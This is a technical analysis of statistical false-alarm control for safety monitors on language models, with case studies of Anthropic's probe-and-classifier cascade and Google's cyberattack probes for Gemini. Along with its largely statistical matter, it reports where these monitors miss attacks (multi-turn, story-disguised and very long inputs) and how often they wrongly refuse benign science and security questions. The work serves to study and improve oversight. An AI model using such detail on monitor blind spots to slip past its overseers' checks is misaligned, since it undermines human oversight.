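One remedy is to merge the 200 features into a single score per conversation before testing. That leaves 10 million tests with a cut-off of about 0.9 in a million, and the operator needs only 1.1 million benign examples. The individual features must stay as strict as before. If the merged score is the highest of the 200, after putting them on a common scale, each benign conversation still has 200 chances to score high, so the average feature can still raise only 4.4 false alarms per billion tests. Merging saves data because the operator measures one overall rate instead of 200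 tiny ones. This helps only if recall holds, and a merged score can easily mask a feature that detects one rare kind of harm.

The 1.1 million examples are also a bare minimum. With that many, the threshold is the single highest benign score, which varies a lot between samples. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting false alarm rate, under which the true rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the intended one. They also derive adjusted p-values that hold for, say, 90% of calibration sets rather than only on average. The adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by about 4.6, which raises the minimum to about 5 million examples. To keep the relative spread of the false alarm rate to about 10%, the operator would need around 110 million examples, or 11 days of traffic.

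### Harm hidden among the benign examples

A calibration set of 1.1 million ordinary conversations would contain about 11 harmful ones. To receive the smallest p-value, a new harmful conversation must outscore every conversation in the set, including those 11. If harmful conversations have similar scores, the chance of that is at most 1 in 12. On a day with 100 harmful conversations, only about eight would receive that p-value, far too few for Benjamini-Hochberg to raise any alarms.

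Hidden harm therefore tends to reduce recall rather than cause false alarms. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the loss on six image collections, where the task was to spot images that didn't belong with a set of everyday photographs. They aimed for a 1% false alarm rate. When 5% of the calibration images were undetected outliers, the actual rate fell to 0.4%, and the detector found about half as many outliers as it did with a clean calibration set.

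Deleting the highest scores from the calibration set is worse, because it also removes benign examples that happened to score high and so sets the threshold too low. In the same experiments, deleting the top 5% raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. When Bashari and colleagues instead had people label the 50 highest-scoring images and removed only the confirmed outliers, the false alarm rate stayed at 0.8% and most of the lost recall was recovered. Using the 50 labels to build a small, clean calibration set detected no outliers, because the smallest p-value that 50 examples can give is 1/51, which is above 1%.

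The service's operator could likewise read the few hundred highest-scoring of the 1.1 million conversations. However, the proof by Bashari and colleagues covers only as many labels as the number of calibration examples allowed above the threshold, which here is one. They used more labels in some experiments and the false alarm rate stayed under control, but those experiments didn't involve rates below one in a million.

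### Extrapolating beyond the data

Setting the threshold from the tail of a curve fitted to the benign scores is risky, because a small error in the fit can greatly increase the false alarm rate. For a target rate of 4.4 in a billion, a bell curve puts the threshold 5.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the true spread of benign scores is 10% wider than the fitted curve, the false alarm rate at that threshold is 19 times as high as intended, and the service gets about 170 false alarms a day instead of nine. The same error at a threshold meant for 1 in 1,000 would multiply the rate by only 2.5.

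An operator could hardly detect such an error in the bulk of the data. Barber and Samworth bound the damage small errors in p-values can do, but the bound weakens as the number of tests grows. For the service, an error of 1 in 100 million in each p-value would allow 20 extra false alarms a day. Fitted tails are therefore a poor basis for promising that 90% of alarms are correct. They may be good enough for choosing which conversations to send to a second monitor, where the operator can soon see whether the number of alarms is far from the forecast.

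### When tests depend on one another

Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers tests that are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence means roughly that a high p-value in a benign test doesn't make low p-values elsewhere more likely.

Ranking all conversations against one calibration set makes their p-values dependent. If the benign calibration examples happen to score unusually low, every new conversation looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is positive, so Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the share of false alarms on average. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studied the same procedure independently. Other methods are less robust. Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, should give a false positive 5% of the time,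 but Bates and colleagues calculate that it does so 20.5% of the time when there are three new cases for every calibration example.

However, their proof covers one score per conversation and assumes that benign conversations are independent, while the service tests 200 features on the same text. Dictionary features may not satisfy positive dependence, because an SAE uses only a few at a time and one feature's activity can reduce another's.

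The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is valid however the tests depend on one another. It runs Benjamini-Hochberg with the target divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For 2 billion tests the divisor is about 22, so the 10% target becomes 0.45% and the cut-off for 80 detections falls to 1.8 in 10 billion. Reaching that cut-off would take 5.5 billion benign examples, or 18 months of traffic. Merging the scores into one per conversation also helps here, reducing the divisor to about 17 and the number of benign examples needed to about 21 million, or two days of traffic.

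*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Benjamini-Yekutieli that never makes fewer discoveries than the original and often makes more. On one collection of 4,289 p-values, with a 10% target, it made 275 discoveries where the original made 225, a useful gain but small compared with a factor of 22.

Another shortcut is to rank each feature's score against the benign scores of all 200 features together, so that 1.1 million conversations supply 225 million scores. The p-values would then be right on average across the features, but too small for noisy features and too large for quiet ones. Barber and Samworth call such values compound p-values. They prove that Benjamini-Hochberg's false discovery rate can't exceed 1.93 times its target if the values are independent. The rate can be much higher if the values are positively dependent.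 With 2 billion tests and a 10% target, it is at least 37.5% in their worst case.

### The alarms nearest the threshold

A false discovery rate describes a whole set of alarms, and some of them may be much less reliable than others. Suppose 60 of the service's 89 alarms have very high scores and include only one false alarm, while the 29 nearest the threshold include eight. About 10% of all the alarms are false, compared with 28% of those near the threshold.

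The statistician Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate estimates the probability that a conversation with a particular score *s* is benign:

local FDR(*s*) = (share of conversations that are benign × density of benign scores at *s*) / density of all scores at *s*

This is the better quantity for deciding what to do about one person. The earlier rule was that an action is worthwhile when precision exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), so the operator should act on a conversation only when that conversation's own probability of being harmful exceeds the same value. High average precision across all alarms doesn't justify closing the account of someone whose score barely passed the alarm threshold.

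The local rate is hard to estimate when harm is rare, because the upper tail contains few conversations of either kind. In simulations by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), reported in *False Discovery Rate Control via Frequentist-assisted Horseshoe*, the usual method based on local rates exceeded its false discovery target even when real effects were fairly common, while Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within it. Liang and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, but the difficulty would be far greater with 100 harmful conversations among 10 million.

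### Raising alarms before the day is over

Online procedures produce a result for each test as it arrives, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values first. Each test uses up a little of the permitted error, and each alarm increases the amount available for later tests.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) illustrates LORD, one of the best-known online procedures, with a system that tests scientific hypotheses at a target false discovery rate of 5%. The first cut-off is 0.00027. It rises to 0.00247 after a discovery, then drops to 0.00057 after a test that finds nothing. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, LORD kept the false discovery rate near 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed cut-off of 0.05.

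Long gaps between alarms exhaust the budget. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, give the formula for an improved version, LORD++, along with default settings. Applied to the service's merged score with a 10% target, the formula gives these cut-offs until the first alarm:

| Conversations since the start | Cut-off | Benign examples needed |
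|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 10 million | 6 million |
| 125,000 | 1.1 in 100 million | 91 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 9.5 billion |

At 80% recall, the first detectable harmful conversation arrives after about 125,000 conversations on average. By then the cut-off is about 80 times as strict as the one Benjamini-Hochberg would use at the end of the day. If the monitor misses that conversation, the cut-off is even stricter for the next one, a tightening that statisticians call alpha-death.

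The opposite problem occurs after an alarm. Once LORD++ has raised a few alarms, each new one lifts the cut-off for the next conversation to at least 0.005. The next user then has about a 1 in 200 chance of setting off a false alarm, whatever their conversation is about. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "piggybacking" for runs of bad decisions that earlier successes make possible in this way.

SAFFRON is designed to use less of the budget. It estimates how many tests are benign from the number of large p-values, and counts only those tests against the budget. But when 99,999 conversations in 100,000 are benign, this excludes almost no tests. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) reports that SAFFRON and a related method, ADDIS, improve on LORD only slightly, and typically only when more than half the tests are real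 anomalies. In its simulations, all three methods lost nearly all their recall as anomalies became rare.

Rebjock and colleagues prevent alpha-death by gradually giving past tests less weight, which keeps the cut-off above a fixed minimum. The guarantee then covers mainly recent alarms, and the minimum can still be very low. If the service's procedure had a memory of about 10 million conversations and used a constant cut-off during quiet periods, the usual form of the rule would permit a cut-off of about 1 in 100 million.

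Human review could also restore some of the budget. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) describe a method that recovers the budget used on a test once someone confirms that the alarm was correct. They mention screening language-model outputs as a possible use. The method would help the service little, because nearly all of the budget is used on benign conversations.

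These procedures suit streams with fairly frequent discoveries. For rare harm, a fixed threshold that the operator checks against each day's traffic is simpler and probably catches more.

### What e-values add

An e-value, another measure of evidence, is a non-negative number whose average over benign cases is at most 1, so a large value is evidence of harm. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg raises alarms for the *k* highest values if the lowest of them is at least *m*/(α*k*). For the service's 89 alarms, this threshold is about 225 million, the reciprocal of the p-value cut-off.

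The main advantage of e-values is that this procedure works under any dependence, without a factor of 22. The average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, however they are related, so an operator could merge 200 overlapping features by averaging their e-values. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to extend online control to streams in which the tests influence one another. Xu and colleagues show that some e-value methods let researchers choose which error rate to control after seeing the results.

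All of this still requires data, because an e-value that comes from ranking a conversation among *n* benign examples can't exceed *n* + 1. Methods that protect against every kind of dependence also often detect less.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared e-value methods with a plain threshold in a language-model monitor. They scored each step of models' mathematical reasoning, as well as conversations in which testers tried to elicit harmful answers. The plain threshold generally kept false alarms within the target and raised alarms earlier. The e-value methods detected more failures in some tests and fewer in others. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of procedure. At best, monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in a collection their classifier had been trained for, but less than 80% in another collection, where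 they used a general-purpose classifier. These experiments controlled the false alarm rate for each sequence, at targets of 5% and above, so they don't show how either approach would perform when harm is very rare.

### The danger of pooling common and rare harms

A single false discovery target for the whole system can hide a family of features whose alarms are almost all false. Suppose 100 features detect attempted fraud and another 100 detect help with biological weapons, so that each family makes a billion tests a day. One day, the fraud features raise 10,000 true alarms and the weapons features raise one.

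A pooled 10% target allows about 1,100 false alarms alongside the 10,001 true ones. Both families have the same cut-off and the same number of tests, so each has about half of the false alarms.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud features | 10,000 | 556 | 95% |
| Weapons features | 1 | 556 | 0.2% |
| Both | 10,001 | 1,111 | 90% |

The overall share of false alarms meets the target, but a reviewer of weapons alarms would read more than 500 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The weapons cut-off can be this lenient because the fraud alarms keep the overall share low.

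Controlling the families separately fixes this. With a single detection, the cut-off for the weapons features is 1 in 10 billion, more than 5,000 times as strict as the pooled one, and the expected number of false alarms is 0.1 a day. But that cut-off requires 10 billion benign examples, or a merged weapons score, and may well miss the one real case. When a miss would be catastrophic, the operator may prefer to accept a precision of 0.2% for weapons and use a second monitor to check the 557 alarms, but should make that choice deliberately and for that family alone.

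Features can also be divided too finely. If each of the 200 features had its own 10% target, up to 20 of them would raise false alarms on average on a day with no harm. Grouping features into families that share a kind of harm and a response is a sensible compromise.

### False discovery control does not limit misses

A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false discovery rate of zero. The service with 100 million calibration examples missed every harmful conversation and still met its 10% target. A false discovery rate alone is therefore no evidence that a monitor detects harmful conversations.

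To find misses, someone has to examine conversations that raised no alarm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automatic detectors had flagged. A sample of that size can put an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the share of conversations in which the system missed a risk.

For the service, that limit would be 500 times the base rate. Its monitor misses 20 harmful conversations in 10 million. To show that missed harm is no more common than this, the operator would need a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with no harmful ones among them. In practice, the operator would have to estimate recall from known harmful examples and hope that they resemble the real ones.

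### Use in language-model monitors so far

There seems to be no public account of a deployed language-model monitor that controls the false discovery rate across its traffic. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used individual parts of the method.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, come closest. They compute several existing measures of a model's uncertainty for each prompt, turn them into conformal p-values and combine them with a rule based on Benjamini-Yekutieli. This limits the false alarm rate for each prompt, but not the share of all alarms that are false, which also depends on how often the model makes things up.

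Bista and colleagues used conformal thresholds to control false alarms on legitimate emails. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the thresholds cut the false alarm rate from 4% to 0.8%, while recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails were phishing, precision would rise from about 32% to 69%. At the service's base rate of 0.001%, precision with the conformal thresholds would be only about 0.1%.

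Corrections for multiple tests appear more often in audits. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) divides a 5% error budget among the possible new kinds of misbehaviour, so that an audit is unlikely to miss any kind above a certain frequency. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when testing whether a change to a model has altered its behaviour in unintended ways. This method needs more computation as the number of hypotheses and tests grows, and the paper recommends it for audits after the fact rather than for real-time monitoring.

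## Anthropic's probe and classifier on live Claude traffic

Anthropic fixes thresholds in advance and measures how often live traffic crosses them. This lets a monitor stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, without waiting for a whole day's p-values. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes such a system and reports how it performed on a month of Claude traffic in December 2025. The system is designed to catch jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

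### From a probe score to a refusal

The alarm unit is an exchange, meaning a user's input and the model's reply. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply, a linear probe reads its activations and updates a score at every token. If the score crosses a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, which reads the text itself. This classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model, that Anthropic trained further on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The decision then rests on both scores:

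final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, where zero means that harm is as likely as not. A logit of 5 corresponds to a 99% probability of harm, and −5 to less than 1%. The probe's score still counts after escalation, so the classifier's score must be well below zero to offset a high probe score. If the final threshold were zero and the probe gave a score of 4, the reply would continue only if the classifier's score were below about −4.9.

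A user notices an escalation only if it ends in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to passing a request to a manager. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar cascade that uses a prompted language model as the second stage.

### Keeping one stray token from raising an alarm

A single score above the threshold escalates the exchange, so a long reply gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. Anthropic changed the probe's training in two ways to reduce these false alarms.

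The probe learns from scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose a harmless passage scores −5 throughout, except for one token that scores 5. The average rises only to about −4.4. Eight of the 16 tokens would have to score 5 for the average to reach zero. In deployment, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

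The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Anthropic labels whole exchanges, so the innocent opening of a harmful exchange carries the label "harmful" as well. If benign exchanges often begin in the same way, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% for that opening. Anthropic uses a softmax-weighted loss, which gives the error at position *t* the weight

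*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all positions)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how strongly the weight depends on the score. Anthropic set τ to 1. Positions with low scores then have almost no weight, so the probe can treat an innocent opening as harmless at almost no cost.

In benign exchanges, the same weighting heavily penalises false alarms. If an exchange has 1,000 positions and the averaged score is −5 at all but one, where it is 5, that one position receives about 96% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% if all positions counted equally. Training therefore concentrates on removing the isolated peaks that would interrupt a harmless reply.

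*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Probes with both changes missed the fewest attacks, and probes with neither missed the most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. The tests held the refusal rate fixed and counted missed attacks, but a developer could also use the improvement to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold.

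### How Anthropic set the thresholds

The paper compares four systems. The first is Anthropic's own version of its previous-generation system, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The second replaces both with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Anthropic set the thresholds of these two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat.

The third system is a cascade of two text classifiers. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic crossed it. That false alarm rate would be intolerable if each alarm meant a refusal. Anthropic set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The fourth system is the production system, which uses the probe as its first stage instead. The paper doesn't give its thresholds.

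| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three systems with thresholds set on WildChat each refused 0.1% of WildChat traffic but a smaller share of live traffic, and two of them refused less than 0.05%. Thresholds set on WildChat can also produce a higher rate than intended on other traffic, as they did on LMSYS-Chat-1M in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, so an operator still has to measure the rate on its own users.

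Anthropic measured the production system in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the scores. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% based on the final score, nearly 40% more than the cascade of text classifiers refused. The comparison is rough because, according to an appendix, the refusal rates come from each system's first week in production, and the mix of users may have changed between systems. Still, the production system's main advantage over its two predecessors is that it costs less to run, not that it refuses less. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over some 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions. One serious weakness is too few to rank the system reliably against the earlier ones.

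### What the earlier figure of 0.38% measured

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change from one to the other as an 87% drop. The higher figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method and measured how much adding classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations, so sampling error alone would allow a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

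The difference between counting alarms per exchange and per conversation may matter more. If a system refused 0.05% of exchanges independently, it would refuse at least one exchange in about 0.4% of eight-exchange conversations. Sharma and colleagues' earlier thresholds were also looser, allowing up to 0.5% extra false alarms on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5% on single questions.

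Their chemical-weapons classifiers also covered a narrower subject than the new system does. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An early prototype, tuned almost entirely to stop attacks, refused about 44%. The fairest comparison for the new system is the previous-generation system in the table, which covers the same subjects and had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower.

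### What a flag rate can show

For 10 million exchanges, the production system's rates mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. About one escalation in 110 ends in a refusal. These counts also limit the system's precision, because it can't correctly refuse more harmful exchanges than there are:

precision = (recall × base rate) / flag rate ≤ base rate / flag rate

If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. Even if the system refused all of them, 4,900 of its 5,000 refusals would be mistakes, so its precision can't exceed 2%. At 80% recall, precision would be 1.6%. The cascade of text classifiers flags less often, so its precision could reach 2.8% at most.

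The upper limit on precision depends heavily on the base rate of harmful exchanges, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, precision could be as high as 20%. For half of the refusals to be correct, at least 1 exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful. That is conceivable if a few people send long series of attacks, since each attempt counts as a separate exchange. At 1 in 2,000, the limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains precision.

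The flag rate determines the false alarm rate much more precisely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The difference hardly matters here because, with 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, the false alarm rate must lie between 0.049% and 0.05%, whatever the recall. However, a monitor that refused 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate, so the figure is no evidence that the system catches harmful exchanges. Evidence of recall has to come from attacks, and estimating precision directly would require someone to read a sample of the refusals.

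False alarms can also be concentrated on a few users, which an overall rate does not show. The researchers found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but give no figure. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology and these drew half of the 4,900 false refusals, the system would refuse about 2.5% of harmless science exchanges, roughly 50 times its average rate. A chemistry student who asked 40 questions would be refused once on average.

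### Why two stages raise fewer false alarms

A cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so its false alarm rate is the share of benign exchanges that the first stage escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage flags. For example, a first stage might escalate 5.5% of benign exchanges and 99% of harmful ones, and a second stage used alone might flag 0.1% of benign exchanges and 90% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade's false alarm rate is 0.0055% and its recall is 89%. On the 10 million exchanges, the cascade would make 550 false refusals, compared with 10,000 for the second stage alone, and would miss one more harmful exchange.

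If their errors overlap completely, the first stage also wrongly flags every benign exchange that the second stage wrongly flags. The cascade would then save computing time but produce the same 10,000 false refusals as the second stage alone. In real systems, the errors overlap partly. Two classifiers that both read the text may well wrongly flag the same chemistry question because it is full of alarming words, while a probe on the model's activations uses different information and may make different mistakes.

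Anthropic's system combines the probe's and classifier's scores, and this also works better when their errors differ. Suppose the two are equally accurate, their benign scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold gives each a false alarm rate of 0.05% on its own. If the correlation between their benign scores is 0.9, combining them with Anthropic's weights lowers the false alarm rate only to about 0.037%. If the correlation is 0.5, the rate falls to about 0.007%. The rate falls because the errors partly cancel when the scores are combined, while the average score of harmful exchanges stays the same.

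*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports less agreement between the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier than between those of two text classifiers. The researchers measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, but only indirect evidence that they raise false alarms on different benign exchanges. The drop from 5.5% escalated to 0.05% refused doesn't show that their false alarms differ either, because a much higher threshold on the probe alone could have produced the same drop while missing more attacks.

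A comparison at equal refusal rates is more convincing. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They also did better than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which slightly favours every combination. This probably matters little for the probe and classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

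The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it saves so much compute. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage ran on every exchange and used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which ran on about 10% of traffic. Together they used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and most of that went to the first stage. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already computed the activations. The production system therefore uses little compute beyond running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic, about an eighth of what the text cascade used. A false alarm from the probe takes only a little extra compute, and it affects the user only if the second stage also flags the exchange.

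### Broader safeguards on newer models

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) said that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards. It later explained that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. An operator can accept lower precision when correct alarms prevent greater harm.

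The response to an alarm also became milder for many users. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers the flagged query and the user receives a notice. Developers using the API still get a refusal unless they arrange for another model to take over. Handing an innocent question to another model does less harm than refusing it, which again makes lower precision acceptable.

The 85% cut in biology handovers that August came from retraining the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its training examples to describe benign uses in detail, then trained it on new data. If that update had removed 85% of false alarms without missing any more harm, a precision of 2% would have risen to about 12%. The 85% is a relative reduction, so it can't be compared with the earlier system's 0.05%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a handover after the update.

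A fall in alarms can also come from a change in what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) says that users of its coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from letting the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules had forbidden. Some of the missing alarms would therefore have been correct under the old rules, so the 60% figure overstates how much the classifier's accuracy improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that its cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

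Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic invites organisations that do research in either field to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their ordinary work closely resembles misuse, so moving them to Mythos should reduce false alarms on Fable even if its thresholds stay the same.

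## Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini

False alarm rates are especially hard to keep low in cybersecurity, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic set most of its thresholds from an acceptable refusal rate, but the Google researchers assigned a weight to each kind of error and minimised the weighted total. They also tested prompts of around a million tokens, and one probe design flagged most of the harmless ones.

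### Attacks and their harmless lookalikes

The alarm unit is the whole input, either a single prompt or a conversation of several turns. Each probe computes one score from the activations of a single layer halfway through the model. It doesn't process the reply, so unlike Anthropic's probe it can't stop an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

The researchers separated benign inputs into ordinary traffic and hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look like attacks. Ordinary traffic consists of coding and chat prompts, including real ones with personal details removed. Security experts collected the short hard negatives, such as questions about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and exercises from security courses. The multi-turn hard negatives are artificial conversations that begin like a gradual attack but never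 become malicious.

The training, validation and test data share no prompts. The researchers set the thresholds on validation data whose ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding, and they deliberately chose ordinary test prompts that were all about coding. The test results therefore show how well a threshold works on a kind of traffic that wasn't used to set it.

### What the error weights imply

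The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised

weighted error = (50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

where the miss rate is the share of attacks that raise no alarm. Their full formula also gives false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. Because the validation data had no hard negatives, that weight affected only the overall test scores and never the threshold.

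These weights apply to rates, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. In the running example, with 100 harmful inputs among 10 million, one percentage point of the false alarm rate is 100,000 false alarms, and one percentage point of the miss rate is one missed attack. The formula gives one point of false alarms the same weight as ten points of misses, so 100,000 false alarms count as much as ten missed attacks, or 10,000 false alarms per missed attack.

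Decision theory gives the same answer and shows where the threshold falls. If an operator raises the threshold slightly past a score *s*, the false alarm rate falls in proportion to the density of benign scores at *s*, and the miss rate rises in proportion to the density of attack scores there. The change is worthwhile as long as 50 times the benign density exceeds 5 times the attack density. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of an attack, the best threshold is the score that is ten times as likely to come from an attack as from an ordinary prompt. For any base rate, this implies

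cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − base rate) / (10 × base rate)

With these weights, a miss counts about ten times as much as a false alarm when the base rate is 1%, and the two count equally when it is 1 in 11.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a prompt exactly at the threshold has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. That may justify a second check, but an operator who blocked answers instead would refuse about 10,000 harmless prompts near the threshold for each attack stopped.

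The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which sets the threshold at a score 50 times as likely on an attack prompt as on an ordinary one. They raised the weight after seeing how many attacks the probes missed, and they report the earlier results in an appendix. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. On 10 million daily prompts with 100 attacks, that is about 49,000 more false alarms and eight more attacks caught, or roughly 6,000 false alarms per additional attack caught. This ratio falls between the limits implied by the weights, which are 2,000 under the old setting and 10,000 under the new one.

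Setting thresholds by weighted errors makes the volume of alarms harder to predict than setting a fixed limit on the false alarm rate. With weighted errors, the probes' false alarm rates on short ordinary prompts ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%. The researchers also tried strict limits, but found the resulting measure confusing because it jumped at the limit.

### Ordinary prompts and hard negatives

The table below compares the selected probe with four other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to judge the text.

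| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, very long ordinary | False alarms, short hard negatives | False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | Missed short attacks | Missed very long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
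| Sum of 20 maximums | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The selected probe was about ten times as likely to raise a false alarm on a short hard negative as on a short ordinary prompt, and about 16 times as likely on a multi-turn one. If 1% of 10 million daily prompts were harmless security questions like the short hard negatives, the probe would raise about 69,000 false alarms a day on ordinary prompts and 6,700 on security questions. A security professional who sent 50 such questions would trigger about three false alarms.

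The false alarm rates for hard negatives are imprecise. They match test sets of only 149 short prompts and 61 conversations, on which the selected probe would have raised 10 and 7 false alarms. From sampling error alone, the true rates could be roughly 4% to 12% for the short prompts and 6% to 22% for the conversations. The rate for short ordinary prompts is much more precise because the test included 33,132 of them. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 770 of the selected probe's alarms would be correct.

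Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall test score despite raising more false alarms on hard negatives than the selected probe. It missed 13.5% of multi-turn attacks, while the probe missed 26.3%. It also missed 20.7% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories, while the probe missed 42.5%. These differences outweighed the extra false alarms because hard negatives count for little in the score. An operator whose customers include many security professionals might reasonably choose other weights. If all false alarms were equally harmful, weights of 50 and 2 would suit a service where about 4% of benign prompts resemble attacks.

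### Why long inputs raise more false alarms

The very long benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by adding the contents of related software repositories before or after ordinary coding requests. They built the very long attacks in a similar way, with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

If a monitor raises an alarm when any part of the input scores highly, and every 1,000 tokens carry an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt will almost certainly trigger one. The false alarm rate rises less in real text because its parts resemble one another. For the linear probe with a running average, it rose from 1.0% on short prompts to 13.6% on very long ones, as it would with about 14 independent 1% chances.

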